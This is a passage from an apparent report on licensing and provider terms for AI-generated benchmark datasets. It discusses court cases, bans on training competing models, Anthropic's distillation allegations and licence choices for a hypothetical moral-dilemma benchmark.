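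Other courts have been less willing to enforce such promises. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a contract claim by the song-lyrics site Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions. In 2024 a California judge dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, which collected public posts from X, largely because of preemption. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts choose California law for most customers outside Europe, so the California decision is relevant to those contracts, though it doesn't bind other judges.

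The court in ProCD upheld the contract because it didn't bind strangers, such as someone who finds the disc in the street. This is the best argument for enforcing a provider's ban against its customers, but benchmark authors can also use it to argue that the ban doesn't bind others who download a published dataset. Customers still have reason to respect the ban, because a provider can close an account without going to court.

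These arguments concern American law. British copyright law has included a rule for computer-generated works since 1988, although the government has considered removing it. In the European Union and Britain, a separate database right can protect substantial investment in collecting or checking data, but not investment in creating it. Nobody knows how courts would apply that distinction to a benchmark in which a model created the dilemmas and people checked them.

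### Why early generated datasets were non-commercial

Stanford's Alpaca set an early pattern in March 2023. Researchers used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 instructions with answers, trained a small Llama model on them, and released the data under CC BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence that bans commercial use. They attributed the restriction to Meta's licence, which allowed only non-commercial research with the original Llama, and to OpenAI's terms, which banned the development of competing models.

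The first reason applied to the trained model rather than the data. A non-commercial licence did not fit the second reason well, because it lets a university use the data to train a free rival to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had forbidden, yet stops a company from testing a customer-service product with the data, even though OpenAI had not forbidden that.

Other developers avoided the problem by paying people to write training data. The software company Databricks had trained its previous model on Alpaca's data, so in April 2023 it released 15,000 instructions and answers written by its employees, under a licence that allows commercial use. Builders of a small moral benchmark can also pay people to write its items.

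### Terms and licences in the panel

A benchmark's licence covers the rights its authors can grant, but it doesn't list the model provider's terms they agreed to. To look up those terms, readers need the generator's name and the date of generation, which are missing from several of the panel's papers.

| Benchmark | Generator | Terms that probably applied |
|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice | text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 | OpenAI's terms before November 2023 |
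| ValuePrism | GPT-4 | OpenAI's terms before November 2023 |
| DailyDilemmas | GPT-4 | OpenAI's business terms, which preceded the Services Agreement |
| UniMoral | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Meta's licences for those models |
| Artificial Moral Assistants | Two GPT-4o models | OpenAI's business terms or its 2025 Services Agreement |
| Value-Informed Actions | Not named | Unknown |
| MoReBench, longer versions | Not named | Unknown |

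We assume in the table that the teams used OpenAI's own service rather than Microsoft's. It is unclear which OpenAI agreement applied to the Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark, but this makes little difference, because the *Business Terms* (2023) had the same ban on competing models and the same exception for classifiers as the agreement that replaced them. If a paper doesn't name its generator, a reader can't tell whether any ban applies. The model could have come from Anthropic, whose policy is broader, or been an open model with no restrictions on training.

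Unusually, the Allen Institute for AI released the ValuePrism dataset under its own licence, ImpACT, which users must accept before they download the files. Each downloader makes an agreement with the institute, so the licence's conditions don't depend on copyright alone. Someone who gets a copy from a third party may not have agreed to them.

ValuePrism also shows how vague "compete" is. Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido on ValuePrism's GPT-4-written entries and released it publicly. Under OpenAI's later business terms, the exception for classifiers wouldn't cover a released model. But Kaleido would need an exception only if it competes with OpenAI's products, and a small model that lists the values at stake in a situation competes only weakly with ChatGPT.

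Authors should put a model provider's terms in the provenance notes, since ordinary licences already go missing when people copy datasets between sites. The licence field in the Croissant file that NeurIPS requires and the licence entry on a dataset card are not meant for these terms.

### Enforcement so far

Lemley and Henderson wrote in 2024 that AI companies had not tried to enforce their restrictions in court. The best-known action since then came in February 2026, when Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, which means training their models on Claude's answers. According to longform.social's *Anthropic alleges large-scale distillation campaigns targeting Claude* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 16 million interactions through around 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

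SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that critics called the complaint hypocritical because Anthropic had itself collected training data from the public internet. Anthropic answered that distillation is legitimate if developers follow the rules for licensed, open-source technology. The dispute gives little guidance on published datasets, since the accusation was about people who had opened accounts and queried Claude themselves.

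In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, complaining that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools. It said at the time that access for benchmarking and safety evaluation would continue. AI Hackers, an anonymous website, instead gives benchmarking and safety testing as the reason for the cutoff.

Neither case involved a research benchmark or a third party who had trained on one. Providers would probably have little interest in pursuing either. Anthropic's case involved 16 million interactions, 8,000 times the number of items in a benchmark of 2,000 dilemmas, and a rival would learn much less about Claude from short dilemmas about neighbours than from long programming sessions. A team that released millions of raw generations along with its prompts would face a greater risk.

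### Choosing a licence for one benchmark

The team behind the invented neighbour benchmark wants to release its 2,000 GPT-4o dilemmas, their human labels and the 50 examples from the prompt.

The team's rights vary across this material. Students wrote the 50 examples, so the team needs their permission to publish them. Some of the editors' changes to the 450 reworded dilemmas may qualify for copyright, though correcting a name or a comma wouldn't be enough. The other 1,550 dilemmas probably have no copyright in the United States. The individual votes are close to plain facts, so they have little or no protection either, even though they cost the most to produce.

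| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY for everything | Familiar, and allows companies to run the test | Suggests that the team has rights in all 2,000 dilemmas |
| CC BY-NC for everything | Discourages some commercial training | May stop companies from running the test, and doesn't match OpenAI's ban |
| CC BY for the human contributions, and no claim to the rest | Accurate about the team's rights | Users have to check which part they are using |
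| An agreement that each user accepts before download | Can ban training on the test, even without copyright | Adds work for auditors, and may not bind someone who gets a leaked copy |

For the public half of the benchmark, the third option is best. The team already records who wrote and edited each item, so it can add the licence as another column. It should give up any rights it might have in the unedited dilemmas, for example with the CC0 waiver, so that users in countries with different rules don't have to guess whether those rights exist. CC BY requires users to credit the team, which scientists would normally do anyway.

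The dataset card should also include a short notice, for example that gpt-4o-2024-05-13 wrote the scenarios in June 2024 and that OpenAI's terms at that time barred its customers from using output to develop competing models. The notice doesn't bind anyone who never accepted those terms, but it lets a company's lawyers decide whether to use the dataset without having to find an old contract. The team should archive a copy of the terms with its generation log, because providers replace them often.

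For the private half, the team should use an agreement that bans sharing it or training any model on it, including models that don't compete with OpenAI's. The purpose is to keep the test uncontaminated rather than to protect OpenAI.

The financial risk to the team seems small. OpenAI's *Business Terms* generally limit each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which for a project this size might be less than $100. The limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct or to a customer's duty to cover certain third-party claims. Losing API access mid-project would probably harm the team more.

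If the team were starting again, it could avoid most of these questions by generating the dilemmas with an open-weight model under a permissive licence. One option is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which grades answers for *MoReBench*. OpenAI released it under Apache 2.0, and the team could run it on its own computers without using OpenAI's API. The team would still have to tell readers that a model wrote the dilemmas, but it wouldn't have to explain a ban on training.
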